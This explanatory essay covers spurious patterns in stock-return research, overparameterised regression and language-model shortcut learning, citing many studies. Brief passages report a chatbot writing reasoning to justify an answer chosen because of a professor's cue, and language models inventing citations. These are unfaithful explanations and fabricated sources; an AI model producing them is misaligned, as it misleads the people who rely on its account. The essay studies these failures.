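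The number of ratios that passed supports this. About 6,000 of the 29,315 had a t-statistic beyond 2, whereas only about 1,300 (4.6%) should have if all were useless. Even if we pessimistically assume that nearly all the candidates were useless, at most about 22% of those that passed would be coincidences. But if one in 10,000 sporting rules really forecasts share prices, about 460 useless rules would pass the same test for every real one that did.

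Chen and colleagues also ran the search on absurd data, following Harvey's joke about choosing shares by the letters in their ticker symbols. They formed 3,160 strategies from the first three letters and kept those with a t-statistic above 2, which later returned about zero. They tested only about a tenth as many ticker strategies as accounting ratios, so the amount of searching can't explain why the ticker strategies failed.

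A simple model that Chen and colleagues use helps to explain the difference. A strategy's average return in the original period is a lasting part plus noise, and only the lasting part continues. Suppose that among the candidates the lasting part is normally distributed around zero with variance v, and that the noise has variance s². The expected later return is then this fraction of the original one:

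$$\frac{v}{v+s^2}$$

For ticker letters, v is close to zero, so almost none of the return survives. For accounting ratios and published predictors, if half the return survives and the lasting part doesn't change, v must be about equal to s².

The number of strategies doesn't appear in the formula, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the amount of data mining is irrelevant. This is correct if the extra candidates are as plausible as the existing ones. In practice, someone who has run out of accounting ratios will usually move on to less plausible data, such as farm statistics or football results, which lowers v.

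### Why did half the return disappear?

The study could mean that economic theory adds almost nothing, and that economists have mostly mined data and then written explanations for what they found. Chen and colleagues say their results make this hard to rule out, at least for research published between 1973 and 2016.

Chen and colleagues tested a more specific defence of theory, that predictors explained by risk should last longer than those explained by mispricing. Under a risk explanation, certain shares earn more because they lose money at bad times, and that reward should persist even when everyone knows about it. Mispricing means that investors make mistakes, which traders would correct once they were widely known. Based on the original papers, Chen and colleagues classed 34 predictors as risk, 105 as mispricing and 34 as undecided. The risk-based predictors lost about 66% of their return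 after the original period, compared with 43% for the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it is no evidence that the risk explanations helped.

Only 24 predictors came with a mathematical model. The more elaborate the model, the worse the predictor did afterwards, though just six had the most elaborate kind. Chen and colleagues make a more modest claim in the abstract of a December 2025 revision, reporting that about half the predictability remains in many categories of research and that only research with no firm explanation shows signs of beating the mined ratios.

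Another reading is that the theories were good but publication reduced the profits. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied 97 published predictors. Compared with the original sample period, returns were 26% lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58% lower after publication. Coincidences fade as soon as the original sample ends, even if nobody has read the paper, so McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that data mining could explain. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors trading on the published research.

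The mined ratios weaken this explanation, because they lost as much of their return as the published predictors did, even though most had never appeared in a journal. Chen and colleagues found broadly similar results for the ratios that didn't resemble published predictors. Investors could have found the patterns without academic help, especially once fast internet access made company data easy to obtain.

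We can't tell from the data which explanation is right. Chen and colleagues split each predictor's record at the end of the original sample, at the arrival of high-speed internet, and at the date that best fitted a break in the returns. Average returns fell by about half or more after each of these dates. A typical strategy's monthly return has a standard deviation of 3.5%, so its average over 60 months has a standard error of 3.5/√60, or 0.45%. This is about as large as the fall they were trying to date.

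A third possibility is that theory helps mainly by showing which data to examine. This fits the failure of the ticker letters and the success of the accounting ratios better than the claim that domain knowledge is worthless does. The result may also be specific to markets, because a correct theory of share prices stops working once traders compete to profit from it, which doesn't happen to a correct theory of pipes.

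### Explanations written afterwards

Theories may also have added little because they are easy to write after seeing the result. Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov demonstrated this in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2025). They searched more than 30,000 signals from company accounts and kept 96 that passed a demanding series of tests. They had language models write three complete academic papers about each signal. The three versions justified the same signal with different theories and cited earlier research, some of which didn't exist.

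These signals may well be real, since they came from a plausible set and passed strict tests. But the explanations add no evidence. If someone can write a convincing explanation for any signal, real or coincidental, then a convincing explanation is equally probable in both cases and has a Bayes factor of 1.

An explanation counts for more if its author commits to it before seeing the data. Zou and Liu's prompts meet this condition because the language model generates its guesses without access to the table. If the prompts had included the correlations, the model could have generated explanations for the coincidences as well as the real patterns.

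### Semmelweis and the two clinics

If plausible explanations are easy to come up with, the lack of one is also weaker evidence against a pattern than it seems. In the 1840s, the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics that admitted patients on alternating days. Doctors and medical students worked in the First Clinic, and midwives in the Second. From 1841 to 1846, 1,989 of 20,042 mothers died in the First Clinic (9.9%), compared with 691 of 17,791 in the Second (3.9%). Many died of childbed fever, an infection that follows birth.

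Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician in the First Clinic, noticed that its doctors and students went from dissecting corpses to delivering babies, which the midwives didn't do. In May 1847 he had them wash their hands in a chlorine solution. Mortality in the First Clinic fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June. In 1848, 1.3% of mothers died in each clinic (45 of 3,556 in the First and 43 of 3,219 in the Second).

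Mortality fell in the Second Clinic too, so we should compare the clinics with each other instead of with their own pasts. If the First Clinic had still been about 2.6 times as deadly as the Second in 1848, it would have had around 120 deaths. Given 88 deaths in total that year, the actual split between the clinics is about 30,000 times as probable if they had become equally safe as if the old ratio had persisted. Someone who put the odds of equal safety at 1 to 10,000 beforehand should have ended up at about 3 to 1 in favour. The calculation overstates the evidence because it treats deaths as independent, when infections come in outbreaks. It also can't show by itself that handwashing caused the change, though the sudden fall in mortality after May 1847 makes other causes less likely.

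Many leading doctors still rejected Semmelweis's conclusion. He blamed childbed fever on particles from corpses, but nobody could show how these caused the disease, and the idea conflicted with the common view that the disease came from bad air or from several causes acting together. Another obstacle was that he didn't publish a full account until 1861. In 1879, 14 years after Semmelweis died, Louis Pasteur reported finding bacteria in women with childbed fever.

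## Can a very large model ignore coincidences without a strong prior?

A very large model can fit every coincidence in its training data and still predict well, but it needs a prior to do so. The prior is easy to overlook because nobody writes it down. It comes partly from the training method, which picks one of many perfect fits, and partly from how people build and scale the features. If this prior suits the problem, the coincidences do little harm to the model's predictions. Economists have disagreed since 2022 about whether it suits stock returns.

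### How can a perfect fit to noise be harmless?

Neural networks with far more weights than training examples often predict well, even when they match every training label, including the wrong ones. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. It happens even though they had learned from results like Leinweber's absurd polynomial forecast to distrust any model with as many parameters as observations.

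In the simplest case, there is a single training row whose target is 1 by chance. It has 10,000 features, each randomly +1 or −1. One perfect fit puts a weight of 1 or −1 on the first feature and 0 on the rest, which shifts every later prediction up or down by 1. Another perfect fit gives every feature a weight of size 1/10,000, with the sign that matches the training row. In a new row the signs are random again, so the 10,000 small contributions mostly cancel, and the prediction typically shifts by only 1/√10,000, or 0.01.

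Both models have learned the same coincidence, but it is harmless in the second. The second model has the smallest sum of squared weights of all the perfect fits. Ordinary training of a linear model finds this fit without a penalty on large weights, provided the weights start at zero. Each training step adds multiples of the training rows to the weights, and this is the only perfect fit that is a combination of those rows. Ridge regression approaches the same fit as its penalty goes to zero, so statisticians call the result "ridgeless" regression.

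The smallest-weights fit keeps every feature but gives each one little influence, whereas Leinweber's search kept only the best accidental fit, butter production, so a single coincidence determined the whole forecast.

### Double descent

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described what happens to the error on new data as a model grows past the point where it fits perfectly. They named the pattern double descent. We can calculate it exactly for a target that is pure noise with variance σ² and p unrelated features, all independent and normally distributed. With n training rows, the average extra error on new data, beyond the noise that no model can predict, is

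$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1}\ \text{ if } p<n-1,\qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1}\ \text{ if } p>n+1$$

The table uses 100 rows and σ² = 1.

| Useless features | Share of the noise left unfitted in training | Extra error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.11 |
| 50 | 50% | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10% | 10 |
| 110 | 0% | 11 |
| 200 | 0% | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0.01 |

(The extra error for about 50 features was half as large in the earlier comparison of ridge and the lasso, which assumed that the features were exactly uncorrelated in the training rows. Independent features are slightly correlated by accident, which makes the weights less stable.)

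Up to 100 features, the table shows ordinary overfitting. At exactly 100, only one set of weights fits all the rows, and it usually contains huge positive and negative weights that happen to balance in the training data. Each additional feature allows more perfect fits, including ones with smaller weights, and the error falls again. This fall is called the second descent when the features also carry some real information and the error falls once before it rises.

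With 10,000 useless features, the model is almost as accurate as one that ignores them all. It is never more accurate, because there is nothing to learn from them. A falling error curve therefore doesn't prove that a larger model has found a real pattern.

### When is overfitting benign?

A useful model has to keep a real pattern while making the noise harmless. In 2020 Peter Bartlett, Philip Long, Gábor Lugosi and Alexander Tsigler worked out when the smallest-weights fit does both. They describe the features by their directions, which are uncorrelated weighted combinations of them. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of these directions, from largest to smallest. Two numbers measure how many directions remain after the first k, counting weak ones less:

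$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\left(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}$$

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both numbers equal the number of those directions. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a fixed multiple of n. The extra error due to noise is then at most a constant times

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

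Overfitting is benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all go to zero as the number of rows, n, grows. This means the total variance of the features must be small compared with n times the variance of the strongest direction, strong directions must be few compared with n, and there must be very many weak directions of similar variance to absorb the noise.

The table shows what happens when these conditions hold and when they fail. The data has 100 examples, and the target is 0.5 times a real feature of variance 1, plus noise of variance 1. Every model in the table fits all 100 targets perfectly.

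| Useless features added | Variance of each | Weight on the real feature | Extra error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| 150 | 0.067 | 0.48 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.26 |

The first model is excellent. The useless features have a total variance of 10, and they shrink the real feature's weight by about 9%, just as a ridge penalty of 10 would. The model acts as if it had a noise term made up of thousands of tiny effects.

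The second model has too few weak directions to spread the noise over, so the noise raises its extra error above the 0.25 we would get by ignoring every feature. In the third, the noise is harmless, but the model learns almost nothing, even from the real feature, because nothing in the model favors that feature over 10,000 others that vary just as much.

The third case matters most for finance. In 2022 Trevor Hastie and colleagues gave the limiting error when all features vary equally. With γ = p/n features per row, γ above 1, and true weights whose squares add up to ‖β‖², the extra error is

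$$\|\beta\|^2\left(1-\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)+\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1}$$

Ignoring the features would give ‖β‖², so the perfect fit is better only if ‖β‖²/σ² is above γ/(γ − 1), which is always more than 1. The real pattern would have to account for more of the variation than the noise does, but in monthly stock returns it accounts for a few percent at most.

The first model also succeeds only because the real feature is the strong one. If the target depended on one of the 10,000 weak features, the model would miss it. Shortcuts are often strong directions too (grass can fill half of a photograph), so a preference for strong directions doesn't exclude them.

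### Twelve thousand features from twelve months

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, recommend that anyone forecasting the stock market use the largest model they can compute. The *Journal of Finance* published the paper in 2024. Their most extreme model works as follows:

1. For each month, take 15 numbers: 14 standard predictors, such as inflation and the ratio of dividends to prices, and the previous month's market return.
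2. Draw 15 random weights, use them to combine the 15 numbers into one, and take its sine and its cosine. Doing this 6,000 times gives 12,000 features, known as random Fourier features.
3. Fit a ridge or ridgeless regression of the US market's return on these features, using only the latest 12 months.
4. Invest in the market in proportion to the forecast for the next month, then move the window forward by a month and start again.

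The 12,000 features add no information to the 15 predictors, but they let a linear regression approximate almost any curved relation between the predictors and the return. Kelly and colleagues argue that because nobody knows the true relation, a larger model can approximate it better, and they prove that under their assumptions this gain outweighs the added error from estimating more parameters. But if the predictors carry no information about returns, there is no relation to approximate.

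On data from 1926 to 2020, Kelly and colleagues report that their strategy's annual Sharpe ratio was up to about 0.47 higher than that of holding the market, with a t-statistic near 3. The strategy also reduced its investment before 14 of 15 recessions. Most of the models had a clearly negative out-of-sample R², so their forecasts had larger squared errors than the benchmark. Kelly and colleagues argue that R² is the wrong measure for a trader. A forecast that always has the right sign but is ten times too large has a very poor R², yet someone who trades on it in small amounts would make money.

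### Does the model learn anything from the twelve months?

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, found the result stunning because most of these predictors barely change in a year, and economists normally want decades of data to estimate their effects. He worked out what the regression does with its 12 observations. When there are more features than observations, a ridgeless forecast is always a weighted average of the training returns:

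$$\text{forecast}=\sum_{k=1}^{12} w_k\,r_k$$

Here r_k is the market's return k − 1 months before the current one, and the weight w_k depends on how similar the predictors are now to what they were just before that return. The weights don't have to add up to 1. With thousands of random Fourier features, the similarity of two months is approximately exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between their sets of 15 predictors. A squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 0.82, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.14. The weights also take into account how similar the 12 months are to each other.

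Since the predictors change slowly, the most similar months are nearly always the most recent ones. The forecast is high when the market has just risen, so the strategy is a form of momentum. When the predictors become volatile, as they tend to before recessions, all the distances grow, the weights shrink, and the strategy moves out of the market. This happens whether or not momentum was profitable during the 12 months.

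Nagel reproduced most of the strategy with a rule that needs no regression. It gives the last 12 returns weights of 12/78, 11/78 and so on down to 1/78, then divides the weighted sum by the predictors' recent variance. This rule took similar positions, performed about as well, and accounted for most of the complex strategy's abnormal return, the part that market exposure doesn't explain.

He also ran two tests on altered data. In one, he added artificial swings to the market's returns so that falls tended to follow rises. A method that learned from its training data should have switched to a reversal strategy, or at least stopped following momentum. The regression still followed momentum and had negative abnormal returns. In the other test, he scrambled the predictors, which removed most of their information about returns but preserved how slowly they changed and when they were volatile.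 The abnormal returns were nearly the same as with the original data.

Nagel objects to using the method with only 12 months of data, which leaves hardly any past months to choose from. With a long enough record, the method would find past months that resembled the present one and average what happened next, which is a reasonable way to forecast.

### Other objections and the 2025 reply

Berk (2023) objected that nobody could have earned the published Sharpe ratios. Nagel explains that they are averages over 1,000 sets of random weights. An investor would have to use one set or combine the forecasts from many, and combining them creates a different strategy with its own Sharpe ratio. Buncic (2025) combined the forecasts before measuring performance and found that the advantage of larger models disappeared. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in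 Equity Return Prediction* that his result also required adding an intercept, the constant term that Kelly and colleagues had left out of their regression. Cartea, Jin and Shi (2025) showed that errors in measuring the predictors can limit the benefit of complexity.

Bryan Kelly and Semyon Malamud answered these critics in *Understanding the Virtue of Complexity* (2025). They replied to Buncic that averaging many small models built from different random features amounts to building a large one. They are right, so Buncic wasn't comparing simple models with complex ones. But this also means that the number of features in a single regression is a poor measure of complexity.

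They defended the missing intercept by pointing out that the average monthly return is only 0.007, which is close to zero. Guo and colleagues reply that the regressions use returns divided by their recent standard deviation, not raw returns. These scaled returns average 0.16, with a t-statistic of 5.

Kelly and Malamud argued that Nagel's momentum rule is an unfair benchmark because he derived it from their strategy after seeing the results. This is a good point about profits, since an investor in 1930 would have had no reason to choose that rule. But it doesn't affect Nagel's claim that the regression fails to learn from its training data, because his test with artificial reversals doesn't depend on a benchmark rule.

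### The historical average as a benchmark

Guo and colleagues added the intercept and repeated the experiment with 12,000 features. They found double descent in stock returns, with the error rising to a peak where the number of features equals the number of months and then falling. But a huge ridge penalty gave a lower error at every model size. Such a penalty leaves only the intercept, so the forecast is the average return over the training window.

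The table shows the annual Sharpe ratios for 12-month windows. Cross-validation here means choosing the penalty each month by testing it on the latest month in the window.

| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | 1931–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Average of the last 12 months | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 12,000 features, no penalty | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 12,000 features, penalty from cross-validation | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

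Over the full period, the unpenalised model's abnormal return had a t-statistic of 3.18, which fell to 1.46 after controlling for the strategy based on the 12-month average. In 48% of months, cross-validation chose the largest available penalty. The median model had 12,000 features but was about as flexible as one with two or three free parameters.

In another test, Guo and colleagues left the returns unchanged but replaced each window of features with one from a randomly chosen time. About two-thirds of the 100 scrambled versions had a higher Sharpe ratio than the real one, so the economic predictors seem to have contributed nothing.

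They also explain why the original design worked without an intercept. A feature that hardly changes during 12 months can act as a constant, so the regression used such features in place of the missing intercept. In their close copy of the original design, with the penalty that Kelly and colleagues prefer, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.46 over the full period. When they subtracted each feature's average, so that no feature could act as a constant, the ratio dropped to 0.12. The 0.46 is below the market's 0.51, so in this copy at least, the strategy's value came from returns that holding the market doesn't explain, not from a higher Sharpe ratio.

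Nagel disagrees with Guo and colleagues about which simple rule best describes the model, but an average of the last 12 returns is also a momentum rule. On both accounts, the forecast summarizes recent returns and depends little on the predictors.

The complex model did have a significant abnormal return in one case, over the full period with 120-month windows and a small penalty, even after allowing for the average. Guo and colleagues discount this result because it isn't significant in either half of the sample or when cross-validation sets the penalty. Their theory also assumes independent observations, but monthly economic data aren't independent. They don't claim that no method can predict returns.

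### How much penalty do stock returns need?

Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, asks when ridge regression on random features predicts returns better than a forecast of zero. The answer depends on the penalty and on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the predictable part of the return divided by the variance of the rest. The regression does better only if this ratio is above a minimum, which is higher for small penalties. If the penalty is too small, the regression does not beat the zero forecast at any ratio.

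For the US market from 1930 to 2020, Laguerre estimates a ratio of 0.68%. The penalty must then be at least 0.0013 on his scale, assuming that the relation between predictors and returns stays the same. The minimum rises to 0.0019 if 75% of the signal disappears after training, and to 0.14 if 99.99% disappears. He also finds that a weakening relation does more harm when there are more features. These results contradict the advice to use a ridgeless fit, at least when the signal is this weak.

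Laguerre then traded on forecasts from 600 features and ten-year windows, with a penalty 20% above the estimated minimum. From 1990 to 2020, a fairly risk-tolerant investor who couldn't borrow or sell short would have valued the strategy as highly as a certain return of 7.95% a year, compared with 2.63% for the zero forecast. The zero forecast held only Treasury bills for all 31 years, because an investor who expects shares to return nothing will always prefer bills that pay interest. US share prices rose about tenfold in that time, so almost any strategy that owned shares would have beaten it. Holding the market throughout would be a much harder test, but the published comparison doesn't include it.

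The benefit of adding features also seems to run out early. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (Coqueret and Laguerre, 2025) uses 600 features for 12 months of data because the empirical gains from complexity disappear beyond about 50 features per observation. Kelly and colleagues' largest model has 1,000 per observation.

### Two perfect fits compared

If large models work because of an unstated prior, changing the prior should change the predictions even when the fit to the training data stays perfect. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (Afsharhajari and Li, 2026) makes this comparison on a different problem, combining US shares into the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio. It starts with 130 company characteristics, such as cash holdings and the previous month's return, and turns them into up to 432 million random features. Each feature defines a small portfolio, and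 a model assigns weights to these portfolios. Here, a perfect fit is a combination that would have had exactly the same return in each of the 180 training months.

One method chose the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, which spreads the weight over all the candidates. The other chose the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which needs at most 180 candidates and is what the lasso does as its penalty goes to zero. The first method corresponds to a normal prior on the weights and the second to a Laplace prior.

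From 1993 to 2022, the dense portfolio did better with up to 180,000 candidates. With 432 million, the sparse one had a Sharpe ratio of 3.59, compared with 3.53 for the dense one. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio this large over 30 years is roughly 0.2. The two portfolios probably move together, which would make the standard error of their difference smaller, but 0.06 is still a small lead. The sparse portfolio also did better at the largest sizes with windows of 12 and 60 months, although the order fluctuated with the 12-month window.

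The sparse portfolio did well on new data, even though choosing 180 features from 432 million could easily have picked up coincidences. One likely reason is that every candidate combines characteristics that economists already had reason to consider. The same is true of the mined accounting ratios that predicted returns as well as published research did. A search through 432 million unrelated variables, such as farm statistics and football results, would probably have produced worse predictions on new data.

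### Writing down the unstated prior

The ridgeless regression on 12,000 features corresponds to a specific prior. Before seeing any returns, we assume that each month's expected return depends smoothly on the 15 predictors. These expected returns have a joint normal distribution with mean zero, and the correlation between any two months is exp(−2d²). We also assume that actual returns equal expected returns, with no noise. Bayes' theorem then gives the same weighted average of past returns that Nagel derived. Ridge regression makes the same assumptions but allows for noise.

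Few economists would accept this prior if someone proposed it openly. The assumption of no noise is absurd for share prices, and the number 2 in the formula comes from a setting the researchers chose. The prior is also strong when there are only 12 observations, since Nagel's artificial reversals couldn't overturn it. It did fairly well before 1975 because markets that had risen tended to keep rising in those decades, not because the regression had learned this from its training data.

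The large model therefore does use a prior, and making the model larger doesn't remove that prior. Extra features increase the number of patterns the model can express, and the selection rule determines which of them it uses. Even the units of a column can matter. On the contractor's six invoices, the smallest-weights fit gave hours and letters equal weight and predicted 450 dollars for Fernandez's two-hour job. If we record surname length in tens of letters, so that Parker has 0.6 instead of 6, surname length needs a weight ten times as large to have the same effect on the bill, so the smallest-weights fit relies mostly on hours. The new fit still matches all six invoices exactly, but its rates are about 99 dollars per hour and 1 dollar per letter, and its prediction for Fernandez falls to 254 dollars.

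## Which spurious patterns do large language models learn?

Most spurious patterns that large language models (LLMs) learn are shortcuts, which persist no matter how large the training set is. Coincidences matter mainly in small training sets and for words or names that appear only a few times.

### Small training sets and rare words

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In fine-tuning, it learns a particular task from a much smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand film reviews labelled positive or negative.

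Among a million unrelated features, the strongest chance correlation with the label is about 0.37 with 200 examples, 0.08 with 4,000, and 0.0002 with a billion. A fine-tuning set of 200 reviews can therefore contain chance correlations strong enough to mislead a model, while nearly all chance correlations in pretraining data are negligible.

Rare words are an exception, because only the examples that contain a word carry any evidence about it. Suppose that half of 4,000 reviews are positive, and that 10,000 words each appear in exactly five of them. By chance, one in 16 of these words, or about 625, will appear only in positive reviews or only in negative ones. Each of these has a correlation of only 0.04 with the label across all the reviews, but every review that contains it has the same label. More reviews will expose most of these coincidences but also bring in new rare words.

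Neural networks can learn a spurious pattern from very few examples. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) used three standard collections of 50,000 or 60,000 small images and added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class, such as the handwritten zeros. After training, they added the same pattern to test images and counted how often the network's probability for that class rose by more than 10 percentage points. With a strong pattern of random noise, one to three altered training images were enough to produce a clear effect. The networks learned patterns spread over the whole image more easily than small ones in a corner.

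Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed, so a normal held-out test would not have revealed the problem. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier case in which a training set included a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier then gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to any picture with a pink background.

Penalizing squared weights weakened the effect, and so did adding random noise to the training images. Limiting the size of each training update didn't help. The experiments used image classifiers, so the exact numbers may not carry over to language models.

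### Testing words for bias

If a word goes with a label more often than it should, the cause may be chance or the way people produced the data. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, devised a test for this and applied it to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The three labels are equally common, so a word unrelated to the label should appear with each of them a third of the time. If a word appears n times, and a share p̂ of these appearances have a particular label, the test statistic is

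$$z=\frac{\hat p-\tfrac13}{\sqrt{\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23\,/\,n}}$$

SNLI has about 28,000 different words. Testing each one at the 1% level with a Bonferroni correction requires a z-score of about 5. A word that always appears with the same label needs 13 appearances to pass this test, which rules out most rare coincidences. A word whose true rate with one label is 36%, instead of the 33% expected by chance, needs about 7,700. Gardner and colleagues found that a very large number of words passed, including "for" and "to", which are slightly more common than expected in pairs labeled neutral.

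They also explain why collecting more data in the same way doesn't help. Imagine someone assembling a set of film reviews, half positive and half negative, in which the word "amazing" is equally common in both. Whenever she comes across a negative review containing "amazing", she discards it with probability r and picks another. The share of reviews with "amazing" that are positive is then

$$\frac{1}{2-r}$$

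If r is 0.2, the share is 56%. As a dataset grows, the measured share gets closer to 56%, whereas an accidental association would drift back to 50%. The test therefore detects more of the biased words in larger datasets.

Models learn these biases. Gardner and colleagues took a small language model fine-tuned on SNLI and gave it single words in place of sentence pairs. On average, the model gave a word's associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher when the word had a large z than when it had a small one.

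If a task requires understanding language, Gardner and colleagues count every association between a single word and a label as spurious, even the one between "amazing" and positive reviews. This definition is too strict for someone who only wants to sort reviews, since people will probably keep using the word the same way. But the association becomes a shortcut when the model has to handle sentences like "I had heard it was amazing, but I left after an hour."

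### Why training favours shortcuts

Training favours whichever feature reduces the error fastest, even if another feature would be more reliable. Suppose a model has to tell cows from camels, and two features are both perfect guides in the training photographs. The colour of the ground is +1 for cows and −1 for camels. The animal's shape is harder to detect, so it gives a weaker signal of +0.1 or −0.1. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score s, and gives "cow" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If p is the probability it gives to the right answer, each training step changes the size of weight j by an amount proportional to

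$$(1-p)\,|x_j|$$

The weight on the ground grows ten times as fast as the weight on shape, and each unit of it has ten times as much effect on the score, so the ground contributes 100 times as much to the score as shape does. When the model reaches 99% confidence in the right answers, a cow on grass has a score of 4.6, of which shape contributes only 0.05. The factor 1 − p has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, so the weight on shape grows 50 times more slowly than at the start. When shown a cow on sand, the model gives "cow" a probability of about 1%.

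Without the ground feature, the model would have learned the shape from the same training, but more slowly. A few exceptions in the training data also help it learn the shape. If 5% of the animals stand on the wrong ground, the weight on the ground levels off at about 2.9, because a larger weight would add more error on the exceptions than it removed on the other animals. The remaining error keeps the weight on shape growing at about a fifth of its original speed. A network with many more weights than this one could instead reduce the error by memorising the exceptions.

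The best-known demonstration uses Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which most waterbirds appear in front of water. According to Yang and colleagues, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 that models trained on these pictures associated waterbirds with watery backgrounds.

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, found that small language models also learned an easy rule before a more accurate one. They trained the models on two million chains of arithmetic of the form

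$$a\times b-c\;\rightarrow\;d-c\;\rightarrow\;o$$

Here d is the product of a and b, o is the answer, and all numbers are remainders after division by 97. A model can get the answer from the intermediate step, which takes one operation, or from the question, which takes two. In one experiment, the researchers corrupted 1% of the questions and 10% of the intermediate steps, so the question was more reliable. The model still used the intermediate step at first. After more training, it gave nearly equal probability to every answer when the question and the step disagreed. Eventually it calculated the answer from the question and ignored the step.

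When nothing was corrupted, both rules always gave the right answer, and the models kept the easy one. On harder questions, with three operations instead of two, the models tolerated more errors in the intermediate step before they abandoned it.

The researchers call reasoning unfaithful if the written steps don't determine the answer, as when a model works out the answer separately. Here the easy rule was the one they wanted, so a preference for easy rules can help or harm, depending on which rule is easy.

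In earlier research, a chatbot that was told a famous professor favoured one option chose that option and then wrote reasoning to justify it. Wang and colleagues also studied cues, using arithmetic problems. The model must find the remainder when (a − b) × c or (a + b) × c is divided by 38, and they treat c = 0, 2 or 19 as a cue that the answer is probably 0. They conclude that such cues encourage models to skip the intermediate step.

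The evidence for this is weak. The main test replaces the intermediate step with a random one and checks whether the answer changes. But if c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever the step is, so even a model that follows every step would give the same answer. The text also reports that answers stayed the same less often after the replacement on the questions with cues, which by the paper's definition would mean that the models relied on the step more. c = 2 is also a poor cue, since it makes the answer 0 only about 5% of the time.

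### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) studies a shortcut specific to language. If training questions about one subject tend to share a grammatical pattern, a model may learn to recognise the subject from the pattern instead of the meaning. In the paper's opening example, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of adverb, verb, name and verb.

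To test this under controlled conditions, they fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 prompts made from Wikipedia facts. There were 17 types of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a book, and each type had its own sentence pattern. For countries, one version of the pattern was the place name followed by "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", and the model had to supply the country.

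They then tested each type of fact with its own pattern and with a pattern from another subject area, such as a question about a country phrased like the ones about genres. They used the original wording and four variants:

- The synonym variant replaces key words with others that mean the same, as in "Whereabouts is Paris situated?"
- The antonym variant uses words that reverse or destroy the meaning, as in "Where is Paris undefined?"
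- The disfluent variant uses random words of the right grammatical type, as in the question about clouds.
- The paraphrase keeps the meaning but changes the pattern, as in "Can you tell me where to find Paris?"

The table gives the accuracy of the OLMo-2 versions that were already instruction-tuned. In each cell, the first number is for the fact's own pattern and the second is for a pattern from another area.

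| Wording | 1 billion weights | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

With the original wording, accuracy fell from above 0.9 to between 0.4 and 0.5 when the pattern came from another area. The largest model's accuracy fell slightly more than the smallest's. On paraphrases of a fact's own pattern, accuracy rose with model size from 0.53 to 0.84, but much of this gain disappeared with a pattern from another area.

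The antonym results are the most worrying, because the models gave the usual answer about as often when it no longer fit the wording. But the disfluent results don't fit the claim that grammar alone triggers the answer, since the models answered at most 24% of those prompts correctly even though the prompts have the right sequence of word types. The sentence apparently had to look familiar to the models in other ways too.

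The design of the experiment also encouraged the shortcut. Shaib and colleagues kept the wording neutral so that it wouldn't give away the subject. For a person's name, the missing word could therefore be an occupation, a religion or a place of birth, and only the sentence pattern showed which one the trainers wanted. The experiment shows that models of all three sizes will use such a pattern when it is available, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary training data contain one.

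Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in finished models, using instructions from FlanV2, a public dataset that writes its tasks in a fixed set of templates. On a task that asks for the sentiment of tweets, replacing words with synonyms gave these results:

| Model | Familiar templates | Other templates |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 (7 billion weights) | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 |
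| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 |

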